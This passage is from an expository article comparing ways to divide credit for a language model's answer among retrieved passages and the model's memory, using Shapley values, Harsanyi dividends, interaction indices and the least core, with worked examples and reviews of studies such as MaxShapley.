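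Li, Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on nine models and a larger set of forecasting questions. Without instructions, the models did much better on questions whose outcomes were in their training data than on questions about later events. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of that gap. The instruction worked best on business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. When the models also wrote out their reasoning, more than 98% of it did not refer to later events, but their forecasts still benefited from knowing the outcomes.

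The two studies had conflicting results for models trained to reason at length. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70% of the indirect questions, far more often than ordinary models. Li, Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models had a larger remaining gap than the others. The different measurements may explain this. Each indirect question had two options, and switching options counted as success, so a model could pass by using its knowledge of what happened to pick the other option. A forecast probability can show knowledge that a choice between two options hides. The forecasting test is more relevant to dividing credit because the Shapley value uses the size of each score.

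Memory gets less credit if the model keeps using it after we tell it not to. Suppose the model still scores 0.2 with no passage and an instruction to ignore its memory, and the other scores stay as in the table. Memory then adds only 0.2 when it arrives first, so its credit falls from 0.20 to 0.13. Each passage gets 0.28, and the three credits add up to 0.7. No player gets credit for the 0.2 that the model scores despite the instruction, so the calculation again has an undivided baseline, which adding M was supposed to avoid.

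### Removing the whole model

We could avoid these difficulties by removing the entire model whenever M is absent. Passages cannot answer a question without a model, so every coalition without M would score zero. The scores with M would stay the same, and we would not have to build a model with a fact removed.

Game theorists call a player like this a veto player, because no coalition without it has any value. M now adds 0.4 in the two of six orders where it arrives first, and 0.9 in the other four. Its credit is (2 · 0.4 + 4 · 0.9)/6 = 4.4/6 ≈ 0.73. Each passage adds value only in the one order where M arrives first and that passage second. It adds 0.5 there, so its credit is 0.5/6 ≈ 0.083.

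*Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) offers a close precedent, in which several sellers provide training data and an analyst turns it into a model for a buyer. In its "composite game", the analyst is a player, and any coalition without the analyst scores zero. The analyst alone also scores zero, because there is no model without data. A language model, however, can answer without passages. If M alone scored zero in the two-passage example, its credit would be 4 · 0.9/6 = 0.60, and each passage would get 0.15.

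Jia and colleagues defend the analyst's large share by arguing that data create value only when someone analyzes them. They add that the analyst has an incentive to improve the model, because the analyst's credit rises with the model's quality. In their experiment with images of dogs and fish, the sellers' credits were much smaller than in a game without the analyst, though the two sets were correlated.

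The argument about incentives may be reasonable for deciding how to pay a company for its work. But M in this game includes grammar, reasoning and the ability to copy a sentence from the prompt. Suppose the question is about an invented person, and the model scores zero from memory and 0.9 with either passage or both. M still gets 0.60, although the model had no memory of the person. Calling that 0.60 the contribution of "what the model knew" would mislead most readers.

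### Requiring memory to arrive first

A third possibility is to keep the scores from ordinary runs and exclude the orders in which a passage arrives before the model. Algaba and van den Brink (2019), in *The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies*, describe the general rule, which Faigle and Kern introduced in 1992. A precedence constraint states that one player may enter only after another. The precedence Shapley value of player i is its average marginal contribution over the orders that satisfy every constraint:

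φᵢ = (1/|Π′|) · Σ [w(Pᵢ(π) ∪ {i}) − w(Pᵢ(π))], summed over all orders π in Π′,

where Π′ is the set of permitted orders and Pᵢ(π) is again the set of players who arrive before i.

Excluding orders can change the credits even when the scores stay the same. *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017) discusses a game in which player 1 has a left glove, players 2 and 3 each have a right glove, and only a pair is worth anything. Player 1 completes the pair in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. If we exclude the two orders that begin with player 2, player 1 completes the pair in two of the remaining four, and the credits for players 1, 2 and 3 become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

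If M must come before every passage, the two-passage example has two permitted orders: M, A, B and M, B, A. M adds 0.4 in both, and the passages get 0.25 each, as they did when memory was only the starting point. The same holds for any number of passages, because they can follow M in any order, and averaging over those orders gives their ordinary Shapley values with memory present.

The only change from the first view is that the closed-book score of 0.4 is now credited to M. This requires the extra assumption that the score is zero with neither a model nor a passage, which is natural for a grade from 0 to 1 but not for a log-probability.

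*What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such an ordering to divide credit among the parts of an agent skill, a reusable set of instructions and files for a language model. Every other part depends on a short description that triggers the skill, so the method requires this trigger to come first. On the LiveMath benchmark, the model scored 48.3% without the skill, 48.3% with only the trigger and 65.0% with the full skill. The trigger therefore gets zero credit, and the other parts share the whole gain of 16.7 points, although they would do nothing without it.

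Memory can also get less credit than the passages even when everything depends on it. If the model scored only 0.1 from memory and 0.9 with either passage, M would get 0.1 under this rule and each passage would get 0.4. If every coalition without M were set to zero instead, M would get (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3 ≈ 0.63 and each passage would get 0.13.

Both results follow from the statement that a passage needs the model. Algaba and van den Brink compare two ways to turn such a statement into a rule. The precedence rule restricts the orders in which players can arrive. The other rule, which they call the permission value, keeps all orders but gives each coalition only the score of its largest part that could work on its own. Passages A and B without M have no such part and score zero, so M gets 0.73 in the original example, against 0.40 under the precedence rule. Unlike the precedence rule, the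 permission value also guarantees that a veto player gets at least as much as anyone else if adding players never lowers the score.

The definitions differ more when the search step retrieves more copies of the same passage. Suppose there are ten copies instead of two, and one copy still raises the score as much as all ten. M now arrives first in one of every eleven orders. With only the fact removed, M's credit is (0.4 + 10 · 0.1)/11 ≈ 0.13. With the whole model removed, it is (0.4 + 10 · 0.9)/11 ≈ 0.85.

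| Treatment of memory | M, with two copies | Both copies together | M, with ten copies | All ten copies together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fact is removable | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| The whole model is removable | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Memory must arrive first | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Jia and colleagues observed the same effect as in the middle row. As more sellers joined, the analyst's credit grew and the average seller's shrank. Part of the change in memory's credit comes from counting memory as one player however many passages there are, but the direction of the change depends on what "without memory" means. Eight more copies lower memory's credit in the top row, raise it in the middle row and leave it unchanged in the bottom row, while the model's score stays at 0.4 without passages and 0.9 with them.

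## Third view: replace the Shapley value with interaction scores or the core

In the game where only the fact is removable, memory scores 0.4 alone but gets a credit of 0.20 because it overlaps with the passages. The credit alone doesn't show this overlap, since a source that added 0.20 to every coalition would also get 0.20. Some researchers therefore report scores for groups of sources, which show the overlap. Others keep one share per source but choose the shares so that no group's total is far below what the group scores by itself.

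### Harsanyi dividends

The Harsanyi dividend, which takes its name from the game theorist John Harsanyi, is the part of a coalition's score that its smaller parts do not account for. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, define it recursively, starting with single players. When the empty coalition scores zero, the dividend of coalition S is

d(S) = w(S) − Σ d(T), summed over all smaller coalitions T inside S.

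A single player's dividend is its own score, which is 0.8 for each passage and 0.4 for memory. The dividends of passages A and B add up to 1.6, but the two passages score only 0.8 together, so the pair's dividend is −0.8. The dividends of memory and either passage add up to 1.2, but the two score 0.9 together, so each of those pairs has a dividend of −0.3. These six dividends sum to 0.6. All three sources score 0.9 together, so the dividend for all three is +0.3.

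| Coalition | Score | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| M | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A, B | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| A, M | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| B, M | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| A, B, M | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The positive dividend at the bottom comes from overlap among the three sources, not from their working especially well together. Any one of them could supply the same 0.3 of the score. The single dividends count this 0.3 three times and the pair dividends subtract it three times, so the last dividend has to add it back once.

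The Shapley value splits every dividend equally among the members of its coalition. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) derives this from the additivity axiom, by the same argument that divided the extra 0.2 in the first two-passage example. Memory's credit is

φ_M = 0.4 − 0.3/2 − 0.3/2 + 0.3/3 = 0.20.

Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that the equal split is one choice among many. Any nonnegative weights that divide each dividend among its own members produce credits that add up to the total. If the passages take every dividend they share with memory, memory keeps its 0.4 and each passage gets 0.25, as when memory was the starting point. If memory takes them all, it gets 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.1 and each passage gets 0.4. So once the seven scores are known, any remaining disagreement about memory's credit is about how to divide the dividends it shares with the passages.

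Il Idrissi and colleagues doubt that the axioms can settle this for machine-learning models. They consider efficiency the essential axiom because it ties the credits to the quantity being explained. They also think the choice of score function matters more than the choice of how to divide the score.

### Interaction scores for small groups

Reporting every dividend gives a complete account of the game, but a game with ten players has 1,023 of them. Interaction indices shorten the list by scoring only groups up to a chosen size. With a limit of two, ten players have ten single scores and 45 pair scores. The main indices differ in how they assign the dividends of larger groups to these scores.

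*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains why there are several interaction indices. The Shapley axioms extend naturally to groups, but there they no longer determine a single rule, so each index needs some further requirement.

The Shapley interaction index measures how much one player's presence changes another's marginal contribution, averaged over the coalitions the others could form. For A and B, the change is −0.8 without memory and 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.4 = −0.5 with it, so the index is the average, −0.65. Single players keep their Shapley values, which already add up to the whole score, so the index does not divide the score once pairs are included.

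*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) restores efficiency. When interactions are limited to pairs, a single player's score is what it adds to an empty coalition, and the pairs share the dividends of all groups of two or more players. The index adds the requirement that a single player's score exclude any effect that needs several players.

Faith-Shap extends the linear surrogate behind KernelSHAP. It adds a term for each pair and fits the terms to best predict the scores of all coalitions, while matching the empty and full coalitions exactly.

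| Index, limited to pairs | A | B | M | AB | AM | BM | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.65 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.70 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.65 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.90 |

In this game, only the +0.3 dividend of all three sources together has to be redistributed. Shapley-Taylor adds 0.1 to each pair. The Shapley interaction index adds 0.15 to each pair, so the pairs receive 0.45 in total from a dividend of 0.3. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticize this inflation, which grows with the size of the group. Faith-Shap also adds 0.15 to each pair but subtracts 0.05 from each single source's score, which brings the total back to 0.3.

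The Shapley-Taylor scores reproduce the true score for each source alone, but they predict 0.9 for the two passages together, when the true score is 0.8. Faith-Shap is off by 0.05 for every coalition of one or two sources. A developer who wants to know what a passage can do on its own would prefer Shapley-Taylor, while one who wants to predict the effect of deleting passages would prefer Faith-Shap.

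Tsai and colleagues give an example where the difference is much larger. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, but every pair loses 0.1 through poor cooperation. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because nobody can do the task alone, and gives each pair +0.1, as if working together helped. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair about −0.09. The same can happen with retrieved passages when a question needs facts from several of them and no single passage helps the model on its own.

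### Separating memorization from in-context reasoning

Allowing a second kind of interaction can also shorten the list. Lou and colleagues distinguish AND interactions, which take effect when all members of a group are present, from OR interactions, which take effect when at least one is. Their method searches for the mix of the two that needs the fewest and smallest terms.

OR terms suit redundant sources. The seven dividends in the three-player game are all AND terms, but three OR terms reproduce the same scores: 0.3 that any of the three sources can supply, 0.5 that either passage can supply, and 0.1 that only memory can supply. Splitting each term equally among its sources again gives the Shapley value. Memory's share, for example, is 0.1 + 0.3/3 = 0.20. The shorter list is easier to read because it has no negative terms.

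Patel and colleagues use the same idea in MaxShapley. If one source supports a key point with a strength of 0.3 and another with 0.5, both can supply the first 0.3, so they split the credit for it equally. The stronger source gets all the credit for the remaining 0.2.

Lou and colleagues compare a model's confidence with and without a premise, and they apply the same comparison to each interaction separately. Their players are words in the question rather than passages. In one example, the premise is that Caren works at a school as a teacher, and the model has to complete a sentence about the job of her colleague Emily.

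To isolate chaotic memorization, they average each interaction over ten logically equivalent prompts, some with different names or irrelevant details. The chaotic part is the difference between the interaction on the original prompt and this average, and the rest of the premise's effect is in-context reasoning. By construction, the three parts of each interaction sum to the whole.

| Model | In-context reasoning | Chaotic memorization |
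|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 39.12% | 7.37% |
| LLaMA-7B | 42.82% | 7.57% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45.24% | 7.81% |

The rest, about half, is ordinary memorization. These percentages measure the strength of the interactions regardless of sign, so they are not shares of the answer. If memory contributes +1 to an interaction and the premise contributes −1, the two cancel in the model's confidence, but half the strength still counts as memorization and half as reasoning. Cancellation was common in the experiment, where the premise mainly removed memorized interactions among many words and strengthened or reversed a few simpler ones.

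Interactions can show where a wrong answer might come from. Lou and colleagues found that the words "Emily" and "plays" together pushed a model toward "piano", and attributed 76% of that effect to memorization. When they replaced Emily with the violinist Joshua Bell, the model answered "violin". A single credit for the question or the premise would not have identified that pair of words.

This method doesn't need a model with its memory removed because it credits memory first. As a result, it counts everything the model does with the question alone as memorization, even if that involves reasoning. The three models are also old, and the experiment used only a small set of questions.

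Interaction scores suit a developer who wants to understand an answer, but they don't determine how much to pay each source. In the Shapley-Taylor row above, passages A and B score 0.8 each and their pair scores −0.7. A company that wanted to pay the two publishers would have to decide how to divide the −0.7 between them, and splitting it equally would give the Shapley value again.

### The core and the least core

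The core starts from the possibility that a group of players might leave. It consists of all divisions that add up to the total score and give every coalition at least what it could score without the others:

Σ xᵢ = w(N), and Σ xᵢ over the members of S ≥ w(S) for every coalition S.

In the three-player game, each passage scores 0.8 alone, so any division in the core would have to give the two passages at least 1.6 in total. Only 0.9 is available, so the core is empty.

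The least core allows a shortfall, ε, and makes it as small as possible. The second condition becomes Σ xᵢ ≥ w(S) − ε. Here B must get at least 0.8 − ε, and A and M together must get at least 0.9 − ε. These add up to 1.7 − 2ε, which cannot exceed 0.9, so ε is at least 0.4. When ε is 0.4, B gets 0.4. By the same argument, A also gets 0.4, which leaves 0.1 for memory.

| Coalition | Score | Shortfall with the Shapley value | Shortfall with the least core |
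|---|---|---|---|
| A or B alone | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| M alone | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0 |
| M with one passage | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The least core modestly lowers the largest shortfall of any coalition, from 0.45 to 0.40, by cutting memory's credit from 0.2 to 0.1. Memory keeps only the 0.1 that neither passage can supply and gets no credit for its overlap with the passages.

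The conflict between the Shapley value and the core comes from negative interactions. *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (2023) uses a theorem by Vasil'ev that if no dividend is negative, the core consists of exactly the divisions that split each group's dividend among that group's members. The Shapley value is one of these divisions, so it is in the core. In the first two-passage example, where A scored 0.2, B scored 0.4 and both scored 0.8, A's share in the core can be anything from 0.2 to 0.4, and its Shapley value is 0.3. In the streaming game, a group's dividend is the number of users who listen to exactly those artists, which can't be negative. However, two web pages with the same fact have a negative dividend.

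Redundancy also limits what the least core can guarantee. If two separate groups of pages can each produce the whole answer, one of them must get half the credit or less, so the shortfall is at least 0.5. With ten copies of the same page, the shortfall is at least 0.9.

If the whole model can be removed, memory is a veto player and the core is no longer empty. The core gives memory all 0.9 and the passages nothing, whereas the Shapley value gave memory 0.73. The passages get nothing because each can replace the other. Memory and A can reach 0.9 without B, which leaves nothing for B, and the same holds for A.

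With only one passage, memory's share in the core can be anything from 0.4 to 0.9, so selecting one division requires a further rule. A common choice is the division with the smallest sum of squares, which here gives memory and the passage 0.45 each. The Shapley value gives memory 0.65 and the passage 0.25.

### The argument for paying creators by the core

In *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026) propose using the least core to pay the creators of material in a model's prompt. The players are creators, such as the owners of retrieved web pages. The full set has a value of 1 and the empty set a value of 0, so the model's memory is not a player.

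They object to the Shapley value because it is generally not an equilibrium. They compare the least core to a Nash equilibrium, in which no one gains by changing only their own choice, because the least core minimizes any group's incentive to leave. If several divisions of credit tie, their version picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. According to Harris and colleagues, this version keeps every Shapley property except linearity, which includes additivity.

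The argument is strongest when a group of publishers could take its pages to another search engine that would use them equally well. But a group's value in this game is what the platform's own model could do with only that group's pages. If the publishers could not use another model, they could not earn that value by leaving, and the game with the model as a veto player would describe their position better. In that game, the core can leave interchangeable publishers with nothing.

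This can happen even without the model as a player. Suppose an answer needs page A and either B or C. The core gives A all the credit, while the Shapley value gives A 2/3 and B and C 1/6 each. Under the core's split, no single group of pages has an incentive to leave while the others stay. But giving B and C nothing would be a poor way to keep both publishing, and the answer needs at least one of them.

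### Finding the underpaid groups

With 32 pages, there are about 4.3 billion coalitions and almost as many conditions to satisfy. Harris and colleagues avoid listing them by a method called constraint generation:

1. Choose a small starting list of coalitions and find the shares that minimize the largest shortfall among them.
2. Search for another coalition whose shortfall is larger than that.
3. Add it to the list and calculate the shares again. Stop when the search finds no such coalition.

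If the search always finds the coalition whose total credit falls furthest short of its score, the final shares are in the least core. Harris and colleagues use two searches that need less computation. One draws coalitions at random, which can guarantee with high probability that most coalitions, but not all, stay within the permitted shortfall. The other prompts a language model to pick a coalition that looks under-credited and then checks that coalition's score, which is faster but has no such guarantee.

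The computation is easier when an answer is scored as either right or wrong. Only the smallest groups of pages that suffice for a right answer need checking, because any larger successful group contains one of them and so receives at least as much credit.

Harris and colleagues tested the method on 32 questions from each of two collections. One was BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents. The other consisted of synthetic questions that a model could answer from either one "gold" document or a combination of two to ten "evidence" documents. They added irrelevant documents to bring the total to 32 per question, and also ran a smaller version with ten. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered from each coalition of documents and then graded the answer, so each score required two model calls.

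The baseline was an earlier method by Yan and Procaccia, which samples coalitions at random and calculates the shares once at the end. All methods were judged by their shortfalls on 4,096 other coalitions.

| Method, 32 documents per question | Calls to the model | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, BrowseComp-Plus | 8,192 | about 0.64 |
| Constraint generation with random search, BrowseComp-Plus | about 2,200 | about 0.64 |
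| Constraint generation guided by a language model, both collections | 64–145 | 0.51–0.80 |

On the synthetic questions, constraint generation with random search had a shortfall of about 0.47, compared with 0.48 for sampling, and saved a similar number of calls. In an example with ten documents, it reached the best available shortfall of 0.5 in 30 to 60 calls, while sampling took about 1,000. Asking a language model for the shares in a single call, without checking any scores, was a surprisingly good start, with an average shortfall within about 20% of sampling's on BrowseComp-Plus and within about 10% on the synthetic questions.

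The shortfalls remain large despite the savings. With a shortfall of 0.64, a group of pages that could answer the question without the others might receive only 0.36 of the value. Much of the shortfall comes from the questions rather than the algorithm, because when a gold document and a separate set of evidence documents can each produce the answer, no division of the value can bring the shortfall below 0.5.

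The searches also credit different documents. Random sampling credited 72% of the irrelevant documents and missed 3.6% of the gold ones. The searches guided by a language model credited 2% or fewer of the irrelevant documents but missed up to 47% of the gold ones. A publisher's payment could therefore depend as much on the search as on the definition of the least core. The experiment compared ways of calculating the least core and did not test whether publishers would find least core payments more acceptable than Shapley payments.

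### Harmful passages and misjudged coalitions

Another advantage of the least core is that it can give less credit to a source that usually helps a little but sometimes does serious damage. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera studied this in image classifiers in *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026). They added a red marker to all the dog images in a training set and to some of the cat images, so that the classifier would associate the marker with dogs. On a complete picture of a cat, such a marker can lower the score for "cat". The Shapley value averages this harm with the marker's effects on partial images, and it often gave distracting features more credit than the least core did.

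Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026) give a numerical example in *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*. Four useful players contribute 6, 8, 12 and 14, and two distractors contribute 5 each. The four useful players also earn a bonus of 60 if neither distractor is present. The Shapley value gives each distractor +3, although the full group would be worth 50 more without them. Two common versions of the least core give each distractor −10.

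The least core doesn't determine each player's credit in this example, because many divisions have the same largest shortfall. One standard solver gave the distractors +5 and −25. Choosing the division with the smallest sum of squares gave all four useful players 17.5, even though their contributions differ. Kera and colleagues prefer the nucleolus, which minimizes the largest shortfall, then the next largest, and so on. It gives the useful players 13.5, 15.5, 19.5 and 21.5, so the differences between them match their contributions.

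A retrieved passage could be a distractor. A page about an old version of pandas might help a little when it is the only page in the prompt but mislead the model when the right page is also there. Harris and colleagues restrict shares to between 0 and 1, so their method could give such a page a share of zero but not a negative one. Kera and colleagues also found that sampling coalitions made harmful players harder to identify, even when useful players remained easy to find. This is a problem for retrieval, where scoring every coalition is rarely feasible.

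The least core is also sensitive to mistakes in the scores, because it focuses on the coalition whose credit falls furthest short of its score. Suppose only page 1 of ten contains the answer, so the true score is 1 with page 1 and 0 without it. Page 1 should get all the credit. Now suppose the model recalls the answer from memory once, when its prompt contains only page 2, which changes one score out of 1,024. The least core now gives pages 1 and 2 half each, because each appears to be enough on its own. The Shapley value gives page 2 only 0.1 and page 1 about 0.99, with slightly negative credits for the rest.

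Harris and colleagues prove that the proportion of misjudged coalitions is a poor guide to how much the smallest possible shortfall changes. As the number of creators grows, that proportion can become exponentially small while the shortfall still changes by 0.5. The change depends on whether the mistakes fall on coalitions that carry a lot of weight in a balanced mix, one in which every creator appears equally often.

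The model's memory makes mistakes of this kind likely. Harris and colleagues told Gemini to ignore its world knowledge, but a single answer from memory could still produce a shortfall of 1. They therefore reported the 99th-percentile shortfall across the test coalitions instead of the maximum. They also found it hard to build questions that required several documents, because models could often infer the answer from part of the evidence. For such cases, they suggest paying creators only for what they add to the model's world knowledge, which is the first view's starting point.

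Experiments on training data do not consistently favor one rule. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) ranked training examples by the least core and by the Shapley value, removed the highest-ranked ones in blocks of 5%, and retrained the models. Removing the least core's top-ranked examples did more damage on data about house prices and diabetes, while removing the Shapley value's did more on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers. These experiments test how much a model depends on particular examples, so they cannot show which division of credit is fair.

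### How publishers are paid now

Patel and colleagues report that some generative search engines, including Gist, promise to pay the providers of their sources. They describe the compensation rules as opaque and found no clear evidence that payments depend on a source's relevance to the answer. Without a published rule, outsiders cannot tell whether such a scheme resembles the Shapley value, the least core or neither.

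Some internet infrastructure companies let websites block AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI companies, or charge for each crawl. Charging per crawl doesn't require coalitions, a score function or a decision about memory. The payment is for access, so two pages with the same price and number of crawls earn the same amount, even if one contributes to thousands of answers and the other to none.

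## Does nonlinear behaviour break the additivity axiom?

The log-probability score is non-additive, but it does not follow that the axioms behind the Shapley value fail, because "additivity" means one thing for a score and another in the axiom. Nematov and colleagues write that the axioms are "generally not satisfied in our RAG setting" (retrieval-augmented generation), because the score is non-additive and a document's contribution often depends on the other documents. If such interactions did break the axioms, there would be little reason to prefer the Shapley value to the least core or any other rule.

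### A property of the rule and a property of the score

The additivity axiom is a requirement on the rule that divides the credit. If we add two games, v and w, coalition by coalition, each player's credit in the combined game must equal the sum of its credits in v and w.

A game is additive when its score function makes every coalition's gain the sum of its members' separate gains. For example, if two passages raise the score by 0.2 and 0.4 separately, they raise it by 0.6 together.

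Nematov and colleagues use both meanings of additivity. They list the axiom correctly when they introduce the Shapley value. Later they describe additivity as the condition that v(S₁ ∪ S₂) = v(S₁) + v(S₂) for any two coalitions with no members in common. That condition defines an additive game, and retrieved passages often violate it.

The axiom holds anyway. When player i joins coalition S in the summed game, its marginal contribution is

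(v + w)(S ∪ {i}) − (v + w)(S) = [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] + [w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S)].

Additivity holds for any scores, however strongly the passages interact. The Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so a source's credit for the sum of two scores equals the sum of its credits for each.

The other three axioms also hold. Efficiency needs only one fixed score per coalition, which the log-probability of a saved answer provides. Symmetry and the null-player condition are conditional, as Naudot and colleagues point out. Symmetry, for example, requires equal credit only when two players' measured contributions are equal in every coalition. If real passages rarely meet an axiom's condition, the axiom is less useful but not violated.

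### Two games with the same credits

In an additive game, a passage adds the same amount to every coalition it joins, so its gain when added alone, its Shapley value and its leave-one-out score are equal. When passages interact, these three numbers can differ.

Suppose one question can be answered from either passage A or passage B, so A, B and AB all score 1, and another question needs both passages, so only AB scores 1. The empty prompt scores 0 for both questions. The table gives the results for A, which are the same for B.

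| Game | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Gain alone | Shapley value | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either passage suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum of the two games | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sum is an additive game, although neither part is, because the redundancy in one part cancels the synergy in the other. A's credit is 0.5 in each part and 1 in the sum, as the axiom requires.

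The equal shares in the top two rows don't show whether a developer can delete a passage with a credit of 0.5 without any loss or whether deleting it would ruin the answer. A developer might most want to know this, and interaction scores would show the difference.

Nematov and colleagues ran into this problem and report that the documents' utility values alone cannot distinguish duplicates from complementary documents, which each supply a different part of the answer. This is true when each document gets a single credit, but the coalitions' scores can distinguish them, because removing one of two duplicates leaves the score about the same, while removing one of two complementary documents should lower it.

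The printed example may not have been a fair test. The question asked which two functions a fictional loom performs, and each of two documents described one function. The model answered only that the loom "performs two functions", without naming either. One document alone might make that sentence almost as probable as both together, in which case the two documents really did behave like duplicates.

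Their account of linear surrogates also mixes up the two meanings. They say that KernelSHAP's weights satisfy the additivity axiom by construction, because the surrogate is a weighted sum. The weights do satisfy the axiom, but the reason is that they are the Shapley values, which satisfy it. The surrogate is an additive game (apart from its constant), but fitting it does not make the original game additive. For both questions above, a complete KernelSHAP fit has a constant of 0 and a weight of 0.5 for each passage, so it predicts a score of 0.5 for A alone. The true score is 1 for one question and 0 for the other.

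### Adding credits across tokens

When the score is log-probability, the additivity axiom means that a passage's credits for the separate tokens add up to its credit for the whole answer. A program that saves the token log-probabilities from each run can therefore calculate the passage's credit for a single sentence or date without running the model again.

Suppose an answer has two tokens. Either passage is enough to make the first token likely, but the second token needs both.

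| Passages in the prompt | Probability of token 1 | Probability of token 2 | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| A or B alone | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

For each token, the two passages share a gain of ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 2.08, so each gets 1.04, which adds up to 2.08 each for the whole answer. On the logarithmic scale, the whole answer is an additive game, since either passage alone adds 2.08 and both together add 4.16. The redundancy at the first token and the synergy at the second are visible in the token scores but not in the whole-answer scores.

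The same answer is far from additive on the probability scale. Either passage alone adds 0.07 to the answer's probability, and the two together add 0.63, so each passage gets a credit of 0.315. Calculating each passage's credit from the token probabilities instead gives 0.35 per token, or 0.70 for the two tokens, more than twice as much.

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment* adds up credits of this second kind. By the additivity axiom, its totals divide the increase in the sum of the token probabilities (1.4 here), not the increase in the probability of the answer. The totals may still rank documents well.

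### Adding credits across key points

Patel and colleagues rely on the axiom for their algorithm, MaxShapley. Their score function assumes that each key point of an answer depends only on the passage that supports it best:

v(S) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max sᵢⱼ, with the maximum taken over the passages i in S.

Here sᵢⱼ is how well passage i supports key point j, from 0 to 1, and wⱼ is the weight of that key point. The empty coalition scores zero. The algorithm has four steps:

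1. A language model breaks the answer into key points and filters out repetitive ones.
2. The model scores how well each passage supports each key point.
3. For each key point, the algorithm sorts the passages by their scores and divides the best score among them.
4. It multiplies these credits by the weight of the key point and adds them up for each passage.

Suppose three passages support a key point with scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. All three reach the first 0.3, so each gets 0.1 of it. Two of them reach the next 0.2, and each gets another 0.1. Only the strongest reaches the last 0.4. The credits are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. In general, if the m scores in increasing order are s₁ to s_m, with s₀ = 0, the passage in position r gets

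φᵣ = Σ (s_ℓ − s_ℓ₋₁)/(m − ℓ + 1), summed over ℓ from 1 to r.

These are exact Shapley values. We can divide the scale into thin slices, such as the part from 0.40 to 0.41. The first passage to arrive with a score that reaches the top of a slice adds that slice, and later passages add nothing to it. All the passages that score that high are equally likely to arrive first, so they share the slice equally. Additivity lets us sum these shares over the slices to get the credits for a key point, then sum over the key points to get the credits for the answer.

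Suppose the answer has a second key point, which only the weakest of the three passages supports, with a score of 1. If the two key points have equal weights of 0.5, the passages' credits for the whole answer are 0.55, 0.10 and 0.30. The passage that contributed least to the first key point gets the most credit overall.

The additivity axiom does not require the game itself to be additive. In MaxShapley, for example, two copies of a passage that fully supports a key point score 1 together, whereas an additive game would give them 2. Patel and colleagues also describe a variant that rewards corroboration, in which a slice reached by t passages counts 1 + λ(t − 1) times, with λ between 0 and 1. The two copies get 0.5 each if λ is 0, 0.75 each if λ is 0.5, and 1 each if λ is 1. Only the last setting makes the game additive, but the same method gives exact Shapley values for all of them.

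The formula also saves a lot of computation. With six passages and five key points, the model makes 30 judgments of support, while the exact calculation requires writing and grading a new answer for each of 64 coalitions. With twelve passages, the formula needs 60 judgments and the exact calculation needs 4,096 answers.

### How well MaxShapley performed

Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 100 questions from HotPotQA, 100 from MuSiQUE and 95 from MS MARCO, with six passages per question. HotPotQA and MuSiQUE questions require facts from several documents, and MS MARCO is a collection for ranking passages in web search. Because the original labels were noisy, two people relabeled the relevant passages. They agreed on 85% to 92% of them, depending on the dataset, before discussing the rest.

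The Jaccard index compares the passages that received the most credit with those that people labeled relevant. It divides the number of passages in both sets by the number in either. If a question has two relevant passages and a method picks two, it scores 1 for finding both and 1/3 for finding only one. Kendall's tau compares the method's ranking of the passages with the ranking by exact Shapley values, which came from graded new answers. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

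With GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, MaxShapley reached a Jaccard index of 0.88 on MuSiQUE using 5.4% of the tokens the exact calculation used. KernelSHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for a similar result. MaxShapley's Kendall's tau was above 0.5 on HotPotQA and MuSiQUE, and KernelSHAP needed seven to nine times as many tokens to match it. On MS MARCO, agreement was weaker, and KernelSHAP needed four times as many tokens to match it.

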